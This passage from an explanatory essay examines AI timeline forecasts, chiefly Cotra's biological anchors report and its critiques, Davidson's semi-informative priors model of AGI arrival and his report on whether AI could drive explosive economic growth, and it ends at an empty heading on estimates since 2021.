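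To count as TAI, the software must then raise economic growth. Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable, so she didn't have to forecast how fast companies would adopt it or whether laws would hold it back. But she did have to assume that an automated scientist would produce a growth-raising technology within a couple of years. That depends on laboratories, factories and construction as much as on software, and the biological anchors provide no evidence for it. If the technology took 20 years, the same AI system would not be TAI by her standard.

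### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost useless for estimating the other. Depending on how well researchers understood how to build AGI, they might succeed with far less computation than a brain uses or fail with far more. On this view, the timing of AGI depends on when researchers find the right methods, which they can't predict by measuring synapses or worms. He also pointed out that people had tried this approach before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and concluded that supercomputers would match it by about 2010.

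Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He gave few numbers, but as Alexander notes, he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) contends that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra explicitly does not make, both about how people will develop TAI and about how her compute estimates should affect overall views of timelines. Cotra's report does allow for a lot of uncertainty. Its anchors range from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a factor of 100 trillion, and it includes a separate allowance for better algorithms. Moravec made no such allowance, since he treated a computer as powerful as a brain as more or less sufficient and did not estimate what training it would require.

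But Yudkowsky's point about methods still applies to the trend in algorithms. Cotra expects the requirement to fall steadily, by about a factor of ten per decade. A new idea could cut it by a factor of a thousand in a year, and nothing in biology indicates how likely that is. Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could let AI do nearly everything a brain does without the huge amount of trial and error that Cotra estimates. He added that TAI could also take much longer if training data for some crucial tasks proved very hard to get, or if no amount of trial and error could teach some of them. He wrote that these possibilities are "essentially not modeled in Bio Anchors at all".

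He concludes that the method puts bounds on timelines rather than pinpointing the most likely year. The anchors work fairly well as a late bound, because if evolution's computation would very probably be enough and the cost keeps falling, it would be surprising for TAI still to be unaffordable in 2100. They provide hardly any early bound, because the only low requirements Cotra rules out are ones that companies could already have paid for. His argument therefore supports the 80% probability of TAI by 2100 much better than the even odds by 2050, which depend on exactly how Cotra distributes probability between the extremes.

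### The 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, in which she moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose to about 35%.

Some of this change is due to a different milestone. When writing the report, she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning research and engineering, because the resulting systems would speed up AI progress many times over and soon be able to automate the rest of science. This milestone is more specific and easier to reach. By the floor rule, switching to it could only raise her probability, even if she had learned nothing new about computers.

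She had also come to think that meta-learning might be unnecessary, which made short horizons more plausible, and she now separately considered the possibility that a scaled-up successor to GPT-3 would be enough. She saw no major reason in the progress since 2020 to doubt that larger models would keep improving.

Cotra's new figures combine all of these changes, so we can't tell how many of the ten years come from the lower bar. The medium-horizon example suggests that the inputs could account for much of the difference. Replacing nine-hour trials with 30-second ones brings the date forward by 11 years, with the milestone unchanged. Cotra moved only some of her weight toward short horizons, so the effect on her median would be smaller. It is safest to conclude that she expected the original milestone sooner than she had in 2020, but not necessarily by 2040.

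### The view from 2026

In February 2026, Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and credited Cotra with predicting the current AI boom, introducing concepts now in common use, such as "time horizons", and getting the scaling hypothesis right. This is the idea that AI keeps improving as developers train larger models with more computation. He thinks she has turned out to be right in most cases where her contemporaries challenged her assumptions. But he considers a timeline centered on the 2050s no longer plausible, because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

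A forecaster can be right that more computation produces more capable AI and still get the date wrong by decades, because the date depends on how much computation is enough and how quickly the cost falls. In a review posted beneath Cotra's announcement of the draft report, one reader called it the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, but thought that the training requirement was probably much lower than she estimated and might fall faster than she projected. In the medium-horizon example, halving the requirement every year instead of about every three years moves the date from 2047 to 2037.

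In his verdict, Alexander also changes the milestone by describing Cotra's forecast as an AGI timeline, although she had said that a transformative model need not be AGI. If AGI is harder to achieve than a transformative model, her median for AGI should have been later than 2050, and the gap between her forecast and current ones is larger than he suggests.

Yudkowsky regards his critique as clearly correct in retrospect, but one participant in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* replied that it wasn't obvious that Cotra's timelines had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. So far, the case against a median of 2050 is that informed people now expect AI sooner, which is evidence about the date but doesn't settle it as TAI's arrival would. A forecast of even odds by 2050 also left a considerable chance of TAI in the 2030s. And since Cotra's definition depends on how software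 would affect growth if people used it everywhere, people could disagree for some time after a developer had trained TAI about whether it had arrived.

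## The semi-informative priors report and AGI

Cotra's dates depend on estimates of how AI models learn and how much computation they need. In his March 2021 report, Davidson tried to do without that kind of evidence. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year since, this person has been told the number of AI researchers, how much computation they used, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson's central estimate was that in 2021 this person should have assigned an 8% chance to AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

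He defines AGI as software that matches people at nearly all mental work without costing more than they would. A single general program or a collection of narrow ones could meet this definition, which doesn't require physical work, adoption by employers or any effect on economic growth.

The imagined person isn't completely isolated, because they know that AI became a serious field and kept AGI as a central aim. In 1956, nobody could know whether AI would become a serious field or a passing fad.

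### Laplace's rule

A simple way to forecast from a record of failures is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely. After *N* trials with the same result, the probability that the next one repeats it is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This equals the share of trials with that result after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

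Counting each year of AI research as a trial gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance that 2021 would also be a failure was therefore 65/66, and if it was, the chance for 2022 was 66/67. Multiplying the sixteen fractions for 2021 through 2036 gives 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. A forecast that starts much too high is still too high after 64 years of failure. The rule's answer also depends on a trivial choice about how long a trial lasts. The chance of success within ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

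### The update rule

Davidson kept Laplace's method but allowed the initial probability, and the strength with which a person holds it, to vary. His rule is

E(p) = 1 / (γ + n/α)

where

- *p* is the unknown chance that any one trial succeeds, and E(p) is a person's current estimate of it;
- *γ* is 1 divided by the first-trial probability, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 makes γ equal to 300;
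- *n* is the number of trials that have failed so far; and
- *α* is the number of "virtual successes", the imaginary successes in the record before the first real trial.

The higher α is, the less the estimate moves. If someone begins at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1/200 when α is 1, to 1/110 when α is 10, and to 1/1,100 when α is 0.1. Davidson finds the change too small when α is 10 and too large when α is 0.1, and he prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the case where γ is 2 and α is 1.

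His central version with calendar years as trials uses γ = 300, α = 1 and n = 64:

1. **The estimate at the end of 2020.** E(p) = 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364.
2. **Sixteen more failures.** The chance of failure is 363/364 in 2021, then 364/365 in 2022 if 2021 fails, and so on up to 378/379 in 2036.
3. **The product.** Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 363/379.
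4. **The chance of AGI by 2036.** 1 − 363/379 is about 4%.

The 64 failures make little difference. Without them, sixteen trials would have given about 5%. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries has no reason to be surprised that it didn't arrive in 64 years. Davidson concludes that the long record of failed attempts can't justify a very low probability. Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% on this kind of evidence must have thought from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

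The count of failures could instead start in 5000 BC, since people have arguably been trying to automate their work since ancient times. If every year since then counts equally, the 4% forecast for 2036 falls to 0.2%. Because technology changed very slowly for most of that time, Davidson gave each year a weight based on world population, economic growth or technological progress. The millennia before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 trials, and the forecast falls only to about 3%.

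### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, but no data measure it directly. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, which are groups of past or possible developments that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | His view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
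| Technology with a transformative effect on work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, he listed eleven major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, which he tried to allow for in the cautious estimate. The class of technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the method. If researchers are working on ten transformative technologies and the same reasoning implies that several will arrive within a decade, the first-trial probability is too high.

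Davidson settled on 1/300, within a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks people could reasonably differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three. It is easier to judge 1/300 by its consequences, which are a 25% chance of success in the first century of research and even odds within 299 years. (The explainer Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) wrongly gives his first-trial probability as 4%, more than ten times too high.)

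### Counting researchers and computation

Far fewer people worked on AI in 1960 than in 2020, so in a second version Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take, and because research tends to yield less as a field grows.

Davidson set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at an ordinary pace would get the same forecast as before. He took the ordinary pace to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in US research effort from 1930 to 2014, and AI's pace to be 11%, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers. AI research therefore goes through roughly two and a half times as many trials a year as an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 ordinary years, and the next 16 as about 40. With these numbers, the formula gives a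 probability of AGI by 2036 of 1 − 459/499, or 8%.

In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. This requires a judgment about how much computation matters compared with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years (about 5.5 halvings). AI researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. This gives a 7% probability of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. After he added other ways of setting the first-trial probability, including two based on biology, his central estimate for this version was 15%.

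### From several rules to one forecast

Davidson combined the three versions by giving each a weight and assigning another to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then revised the weights to account for the fact that no one had built AGI by 2020. If one version had given that outcome a 50% chance and another a 25% chance, the first version's weight would double relative to the second's.

| | Low | Central | High |
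|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar years) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high case also puts most of its weight on counting failures from around 2000, because a computer as powerful as the brain first became affordable at roughly that time. This leaves fewer failures to count against AGI. For the central case, Karnofsky's 2021 table gives a probability of 13% by 2060, which fits the figures in Epoch AI's summary of about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

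The central forecast is nearly twice the calendar-year result for 2036 but barely higher for 2100, when the calendar-year result is 18%. This is because Davidson expected research inputs to grow quickly only until 2036. After that, he assumed the number of researchers would grow at the ordinary rate of 4.3% a year and the largest budget would stop rising, though computation would keep getting cheaper.

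Giving some weight to impossibility also limits how much early optimism can raise the forecast. With an initial 20% weight on AGI being impossible and calendar years as trials, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, but 1/10 gives only 5.9%. The forecast is lower with 1/10 because 64 failures are then so surprising that they raise the weight on impossibility from 20% to 67%.

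### The biological anchors inside the prior

Davidson's forecast depends on Cotra's work more than his question suggests. In the central case, computation gets 30% of the initial weight, and 25 of those 30 percentage points go to rules based on her anchors, with 10 for the lifetime anchor and 15 for the evolution anchor. The other 5 go to the rule based on the value of research.

The lifetime rule gives AGI a 50% chance by the time the largest training run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation a brain does in about 30 years. The evolution rule gives it a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP. The evolution rule counts failures only from 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks, on the assumption that developers would have to run an AGI for at least that long to fix its faults. GPT-3 used only about 300 times this much, so the rule has few failures to count. It therefore gives AGI by 2036 a 13% chance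 if the largest budget is $100 million and a 22% chance if it is $100 billion.

A rough calculation from Davidson's tables, using his central budget of $1 billion, suggests that these two rules account for nearly half of the 8%. Without them, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, the forecast would be about 5%. The evolution rule accounts for most of the difference because it starts late, so past failures count less against it.

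Davidson used Cotra's biological quantities but not her probabilities. She gave a 90% chance that as much computation as evolution used would be enough for TAI, while he gave AGI a 50% chance at the same level and called this assumption deliberately conservative. He also relied on her draft for the future price of computation and how much developers might spend.

Davidson lists estimates of the computation AGI requires among the evidence the report leaves out. He acknowledges that using the anchors "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report", but included them because they led to broadly similar conclusions and seemed to make the findings more robust. This reasoning is fair for the computation version, where the other method gave about 10%, but less reassuring for the overall forecast, which would be noticeably lower without the anchors.

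### How the milestone enters

The update rule is not specific to AGI. Someone could apply the same formula to a cure for aging or a cheap way of turning lead into gold, and the answer would differ only if the inputs did. The two inputs that depend most on the milestone, the first-trial probability and the weight on impossibility, are both matters of judgment.

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether he would have made the same forecast for a chess grandmaster program or a superintelligent AI. He thinks his reference classes would have changed somewhat. For example, nobody would compare a chess program with technologies that transformed society. But he accepts that his judgments "may not be sensitive to minor changes in the milestone", and that the size of the adjustment would be highly subjective even for a major change.

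In Davidson's framework, an AI milestone that seemed twice as likely as AGI to succeed in its first year of research would have a first-trial probability of 1/150. Its calendar-year forecast for 2036 would be 7% instead of 4%. But his preferred range for AGI, before he considers other inputs, is 1.5% to 9%, so the difference between two milestones can easily be smaller than the uncertainty about either one. This may be why Epoch AI labels his results as probabilities of TAI, and why Davidson himself writes "TAI timelines" in a footnote.

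One of the reference classes explicitly connects the two milestones. Davidson got the limit of 1/130 by assuming that history contains two developments that transformed work and society, and that the chance of another in any year depends on how much technology advances that year. He reasoned that AGI must be less likely than a transformative development of any kind. Here the floor rule gives an upper limit for AGI, but only if AGI would transform society, a view he attributes to "some people". A forecaster interested in every kind of transformative technology could use 1/130 as the estimate, and would get almost 8% by 2036 from calendar years alone. The probability of TAI should be lower, because a transformative technology need not involve AI, but the method doesn't indicate how much lower.

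Reviewers proposed reference classes that would have mixed the milestones further, by turning a forecast about what programs can do into one about the economy. One treated AGI as the point at which machines have automated 90% of today's jobs, and another as the point at which gross world product passes some level. Davidson wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would suggest.

### Objections to repeated trials

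The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy. Besides the two above, the reviewers suggested reference classes such as hard business problems, ancient ambitions like immortality and teleportation, and the time from a technology's conception to its realization, as with flight. Davidson did not develop these. He had chosen his own four classes because he could derive limits from them, not because they were the most relevant, so the suggestions bear on his most important input.

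In the report and in his reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson discusses the objection that research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957, yet the model gives that year, its first, a higher chance of producing AGI than any later year.

Davidson first replies that one can start the count later, once success has become possible. His second reply is to split AGI into several parts, each with its own unknown difficulty, and require researchers to complete them all. If one keeps the chance of success in the first century at 25%, this raises the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred. The forecast rises because the split moves some of the probability that the simple model gives to the 1950s and 1960s to the years after 2020.

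This works only because the person in isolation doesn't know how many parts remain unfinished, and it could be just one. Davidson shows that if they learn that three independent parts remain, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is only 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single part, even with Laplace's very optimistic rule for each part. So the objection does little to undermine the prior itself, but it is a strong reason not to use it unchanged once one knows something about what AI systems still can't do.

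His third reply is that the trials are only a convenient way to generate a curve of probability over time, and that other reasonable curves with the same inputs would change the result for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explainer, argued that the prior is "useless" because the first trial isn't a clear-cut event, has no sensible probability, and has no bearing on whether later trials succeed. Part of this objection can be answered. The length of a trial doesn't matter if one chooses the first-trial probability to match, for example by fixing the chance of success over the first 20 years. And the claim that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in its first century makes sense even to someone who finds the first year meaningless. But someone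 can understand that claim and still have little reason to choose 25% over 5% or 60%, and the forecast depends on that choice.

Others may worry that the method would give a decent chance to absurd events, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would differ, because no serious field is trying to find the stone, people have been looking for it for much longer than they have been trying to build AGI, and it is far more likely to be impossible. This defense is reasonable, but it also shows that the formula does little to separate a sensible forecast from a silly one without good inputs.

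### A starting point for a forecast

A prior is what someone believes before considering particular evidence. Davidson leaves out evidence that an all-things-considered forecast would include, such as what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, what fraction of the path to AGI is complete, and when experts expect AGI. He expects people to rely less on his number the more they trust this other evidence, and says that one shouldn't use a prior to guess the next iPhone's release date if Apple has already announced the date.

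The excluded evidence could move the forecast either way. In 2021, Davidson thought the gap between existing systems and AGI should lower one's probability for the next few years, expert surveys and Cotra's report should raise it for the coming decades, and economic trends could point in either direction. So his 8% by 2036 does not conflict with Cotra's 18% for TAI, even ignoring the difference in milestone, because the same person could start at 8% and reach 18% after studying her evidence.

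If the 8% already includes the biological anchors, though, raising it because of Cotra's report would count some of the same evidence twice. The version without the anchors, at about 5%, would be a better starting point.

Davidson also adjusted his estimate for readers who were sure in 2021 that AGI was more than five years away. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed, so a reader who keeps his other inputs, including his forecasts of research and spending, would start from 4.6% before considering what AI systems have done since.

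## The explosive growth report and world output

In June 2021, three months after his report on priors, Davidson published another on the growth of the world economy. He wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to think Cotra's probabilities for TAI, about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, were too high. They seemed high for such an extraordinary claim, though he found them broadly consistent with the survey of AI researchers and with his own priors. Cotra had defined TAI by its effect on growth, so strong reasons to expect world output to grow by about 3% a year until 2100 would also be strong reasons to expect no TAI this century.

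Davidson found no such reasons, and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Suppose an economist accepts Cotra's reasoning about computation but cuts her 80% to 40% because such fast growth seems impossible. Davidson's report might persuade him to go back to 80%, but it gives him no reason to go higher. It also doesn't forecast a date, so he can't use it to judge whether TAI is more likely in 2040 or in 2090.

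### The threshold

Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, is about ten times the recent rate.

| Yearly growth | Time for output to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times as much |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times as much |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times as much |

In a summary for general readers, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson gives examples of what a tenfold speed-up would mean. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at the faster pace. The change from the first commercial mobile phone to billions of smartphones would have taken four years.

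Cotra's threshold for TAI is lower, at about 20–30% a year, so 25% annual growth would meet her standard but not Davidson's. The definitions also differ in how long the growth must last. In the appendix where he estimates probabilities, Davidson requires income per person to grow by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments, requires only one year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak, so a short boom could count as explosive there but not under Davidson's definition.

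### Roodman's curve

Davidson's report builds on Roodman's 2020 model. In the historical estimates behind it, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The growth rate took more than 6,000 years to rise tenfold the first time and about 500 years the second, so simply extending the pattern gives 30% growth fairly soon.

In Roodman's equation, a larger economy tends to grow faster. Davidson finds that the growth rate has historically risen by about 40% each time output doubled. In a rough calculation that starts at 3% growth, output doubles in 23 years. Growth is then 4.2%, so the next doubling takes 17 years, and later ones take 12, 9, 6, 5 and 3. Growth passes 30% after about 76 years. In Roodman's version, the doubling times keep shrinking by a constant proportion, so they add up to a finite number of years, and output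 reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson doesn't take the infinity literally, since physical limits would stop the process first, but he thinks the equation could still be informative before that point.

Because the model includes random shocks, it gives a range of dates for the first year of explosive growth, with a 10% chance that it comes by 2034, a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2065. Karnofsky used 2043–2065 in his table, which runs from the median to the 90th percentile. It omits the earlier half of the distribution, so it isn't a range around a best guess.

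The dates are early partly because the model's median growth rate for 2020 is 7%, more than twice the real rate. In the rough calculation, starting from 7% instead of 3% brings explosive growth forward from the 2090s to about 2050. Davidson built a variant that starts from actual recent growth and gives less weight to ancient data. Its median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 15% chance that it never happens.

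The ancient data are also poor. The growth rate may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE and then risen once, slowly, to a higher level, in which case there is no long acceleration to extrapolate. Davidson found that explosive growth by 2100 remained more likely than not if he dropped the data from before 1300, but not if he dropped the data from before 1600.

Roodman's equation has only one variable, world output, and doesn't include AI. It assumes that a richer world will have more workers, which stopped being true of developed countries around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. Davidson therefore concludes that we shouldn't trust models of this kind unless AI can replace human workers. But if the curve applies only once such AI exists, it can't be evidence of when such AI will arrive. If nobody built AI that could replace workers until 2080,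 the forecast of 2043 would be wrong.

### Why AI could make growth accelerate

The case for explosive growth doesn't depend on Roodman's dates. Davidson also makes it with standard models of how economies grow, of which this is a simple example:

Y = A × K^α × L^γ

where

- *Y* is output;
- *A* is the level of technology;
- *K* is capital, such as machines, buildings and computers;
- *L* is labor; and
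- *α* and *γ* measure how strongly output responds to capital and to labor.

Davidson takes α to be about 0.4, based on capital's share of income. If γ is 0.5, they add up to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 stands for land and other natural resources that investment can't increase.

Investment alone can't keep growth going. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by about 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). The next 32% requires twice as many new machines as the last. In an explanation for general readers, Davidson says that a billion new laptops would make many people more productive, but after ten billion, hardly anyone would be left to use the next billion.

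AI systems are a form of capital. If they could do any job, people could invest in more labor just as they invest in more machines. The exponent on capital would rise from 0.4 to 0.9, so doubling capital would raise output by 87%.

Any number of factories can use the same design at once, so an improvement in technology makes all of them more productive. Doubling both capital and technology multiplies output by 3.7. Economists call this increasing returns, because doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

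But research keeps getting harder. Davidson uses an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on twentieth-century American data, which implies that each 1% improvement in technology raises the research effort needed for the next by about 3%. So growth accelerates only if each 1% improvement increases actual research effort by more than 3%.

Whether it does depends on reinvestment. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. People invest some of the extra output in capital, which raises output again, and so on, until output and capital are both higher by 1/(1 − α) percent. If β is the exponent on capital in research, research effort rises by β/(1 − α) percent. Davidson works out the first and last rows of this table, and the middle two come from applying his formula to the same numbers.

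| What machines can replace | α | β | Extra research effort | More than 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither researchers nor other workers | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7% | No |
| Researchers only | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5% | No |
| Other workers only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4% | Yes |
| All workers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9% | Yes |

In the first case, which is roughly the present one, steady growth depends on a rising number of researchers. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so Davidson thinks economic growth will probably slow too without advanced AI. With AI that can do every job, the feedback is three times as strong as it needs to be, so he isn't convinced by the objection that research gets harder.

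The second row matters for PASTA, AI that automates research. In this model, automating research alone would raise growth for a while but wouldn't cause lasting acceleration. Davidson replies that finding ways to automate tasks is itself research, so automated researchers would probably automate the rest of the economy. This is plausible, but someone would still have to build the robots and factories, so explosive growth could come well after PASTA.

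Davidson thinks the same feedback explains why growth accelerated before about 1880. Better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, which helped feed still more people. He cites the economist Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago. By 1500, the more people a region had started with, the more advanced its technology was. This fits the theory, but there are only five cases, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

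### What growth experts expected

Most of the long-range forecasts Davidson found assume that technology will keep improving at its recent pace, so they rule out explosive growth. He gave more weight to a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues, in which experts estimated average growth in world output per person up to 2100. Their combined forecast had a mean of 2.1% a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. No expert thought the average had even a 10% chance of exceeding 6%. Taken literally, the distribution fitted to their answers puts the probability of explosive growth far below 1%.

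The survey asked about average growth over the century, not growth in the fastest decade. If growth were 2% a year for 70 years and 30% for ten, the average would be only about 5%. The experts didn't have to say how likely they thought such a decade was, and any probability below 10% might not have shown up in their answers. The survey also gave them growth data only for 1900–2000 and no information about AI. On average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, where 5 means someone who has studied the subject without specializing in it.

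These are good reasons not to read the survey as a confident rejection of explosive growth. Still, the experts were free to consider AI, and their answers are strong evidence that explosive growth wasn't a mainstream expectation in 2018. Davidson considers these answers the most compelling evidence against explosive growth from conventional forecasting, and says he would like to know the experts' reasons.

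### Davidson's probability

Davidson's headline figure is that explosive growth this century is more than 10% likely. This is a minimum. He reaches it by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. His central estimate is about 30% in the report and about 25% in the summary. The report's figure comes from several steps:

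1. **The AI.** He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be a "virtual worker", AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. The 20 years to 2100 allow time for growth to build up.
2. **The tendency.** If so, there is an 80% chance that such AI would tend to produce explosive growth.
3. **The obstacles.** There is a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. Together with the previous step, this gives 60%.
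4. **The total.** 45% × 60% is 27%. A small chance of explosive growth without such AI brings it to about 28%, which he rounds to 30%.

Davidson warns that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

Only the second and third steps come from economics. For the first, he gave 70% of the weight to Cotra's framework and 15% each to the expert survey and his own priors. He treated all three as forecasts of a virtual worker, although they concern TAI, HLMI and AGI respectively. His 30% is partly based on these forecasts, so it can't independently confirm them.

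Davidson's estimate is also much lower than Cotra's 80% for TAI by 2100. Part of the difference comes from his higher growth threshold and the years he allows for growth to build up. But he was also less optimistic about AI. Using Cotra's framework, he put the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 at about 50%, while her best guess gave about 70%.

### Bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed the report, thought 30% growth was very unlikely, mainly because the tasks machines can't do would limit the whole economy. As each activity becomes more productive, its price falls, and people spend more of their money on whatever is still slow and expensive. Farming once made up about half of the American economy and now accounts for a couple of percent. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but corn is now so cheap that even gains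 like this barely affect GDP. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, yet overall growth has, if anything, slowed.

Davidson accepts that this explains why past automation didn't speed up growth. In his report he replies that no such tasks would remain if AI could do everything, and that growth could be very fast for a time even if some did.

How fast depends on how badly tasks substitute for one another. Suppose AI made half of all tasks unlimited and free. In an exchange about the review, Jones estimated that income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson used a less pessimistic value for substitution and got a fourfold increase. Erdil and Besiroglu also let the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which gives the formula

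increase in output = f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where *f* is the fraction of tasks that AI can't do, and *ρ* is a negative number that is further below zero the worse tasks substitute for one another. With half of the tasks left and ρ at −0.5, which is the value Davidson used, output rises eightfold. With a tenth of the tasks left and ρ at −1, it rises a hundredfold.

A large increase in output is explosive only if it happens quickly. At 30% growth a year, output quadruples in a little over five years. A fourfold increase could therefore meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition but not Davidson's, which requires at least ten years of such growth, or about a fourteenfold increase. A hundredfold increase would take about 17.5 years at that rate. The bottleneck objection is therefore strong if AI leaves half of all tasks to people and much weaker if it leaves a tenth. The economic models don't predict what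 share AI will leave.

Jones also doubted that machines could do more of everything, even if they could do every task. More self-driving cars would not get anyone across town faster, and could make traffic worse. Faster travel requires new inventions, which require experiments, and some experiments can't begin until someone builds the equipment, such as a larger particle collider. Workers and owners with something to lose, such as doctors, pilots and airlines, would try to block the changes.

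Davidson replied that AI could provide a great deal without new infrastructure, including expert medical advice, teaching and software. He also argued that if one region let AI automate its economy, others would probably follow or be left behind. In the report he notes that China has grown by almost 10% a year for decades, though by catching up with richer countries, and that some businesses already grow by 30%. These examples make 30% growth imaginable, but they don't show that a whole economy could grow that fast. A growing business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole can't do. Davidson says he spent very little time on this question, so the 25% he gives to unforeseen bottlenecks is among his least supported numbers.

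### Precedent and early signs

Davidson also argued that growth has risen tenfold before, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise shouldn't be dismissed out of hand. Jones pointed out that this ratio depends on uncertain estimates of very low growth long ago. If growth was once close to zero, it has already risen by a factor of hundreds or more, and the same argument would make 300% growth plausible. The data clearly show only a rise of about three percentage points.

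Davidson conceded that the exact ratio is unreliable, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to rule out 3% growth, and would have been wrong. That is a fair answer to anyone who considers 30% growth impossible because it has never happened, but it isn't a reason to expect such growth. Jones said that 30% growth would be more plausible if it lasted only about a decade. After 25 years at that rate, output would be about 700 times as large.

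If explosive growth were close, economic statistics should already show signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs with seven tests on American data, which ran to about 2014. Five suggested that the economy wasn't heading toward explosive growth, and the other two suggested that it would get there only around 2100. This made Davidson think explosive growth before 2040 was less likely, but didn't much change his view of 2050–2100. The tests conflict with Roodman's curve, which gives a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2043. They are a better guide to the near future than the curve, because they measure recent changes in the economy instead of extending a trend that world output has lagged behind since about 1970.

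### Estimates since 2021

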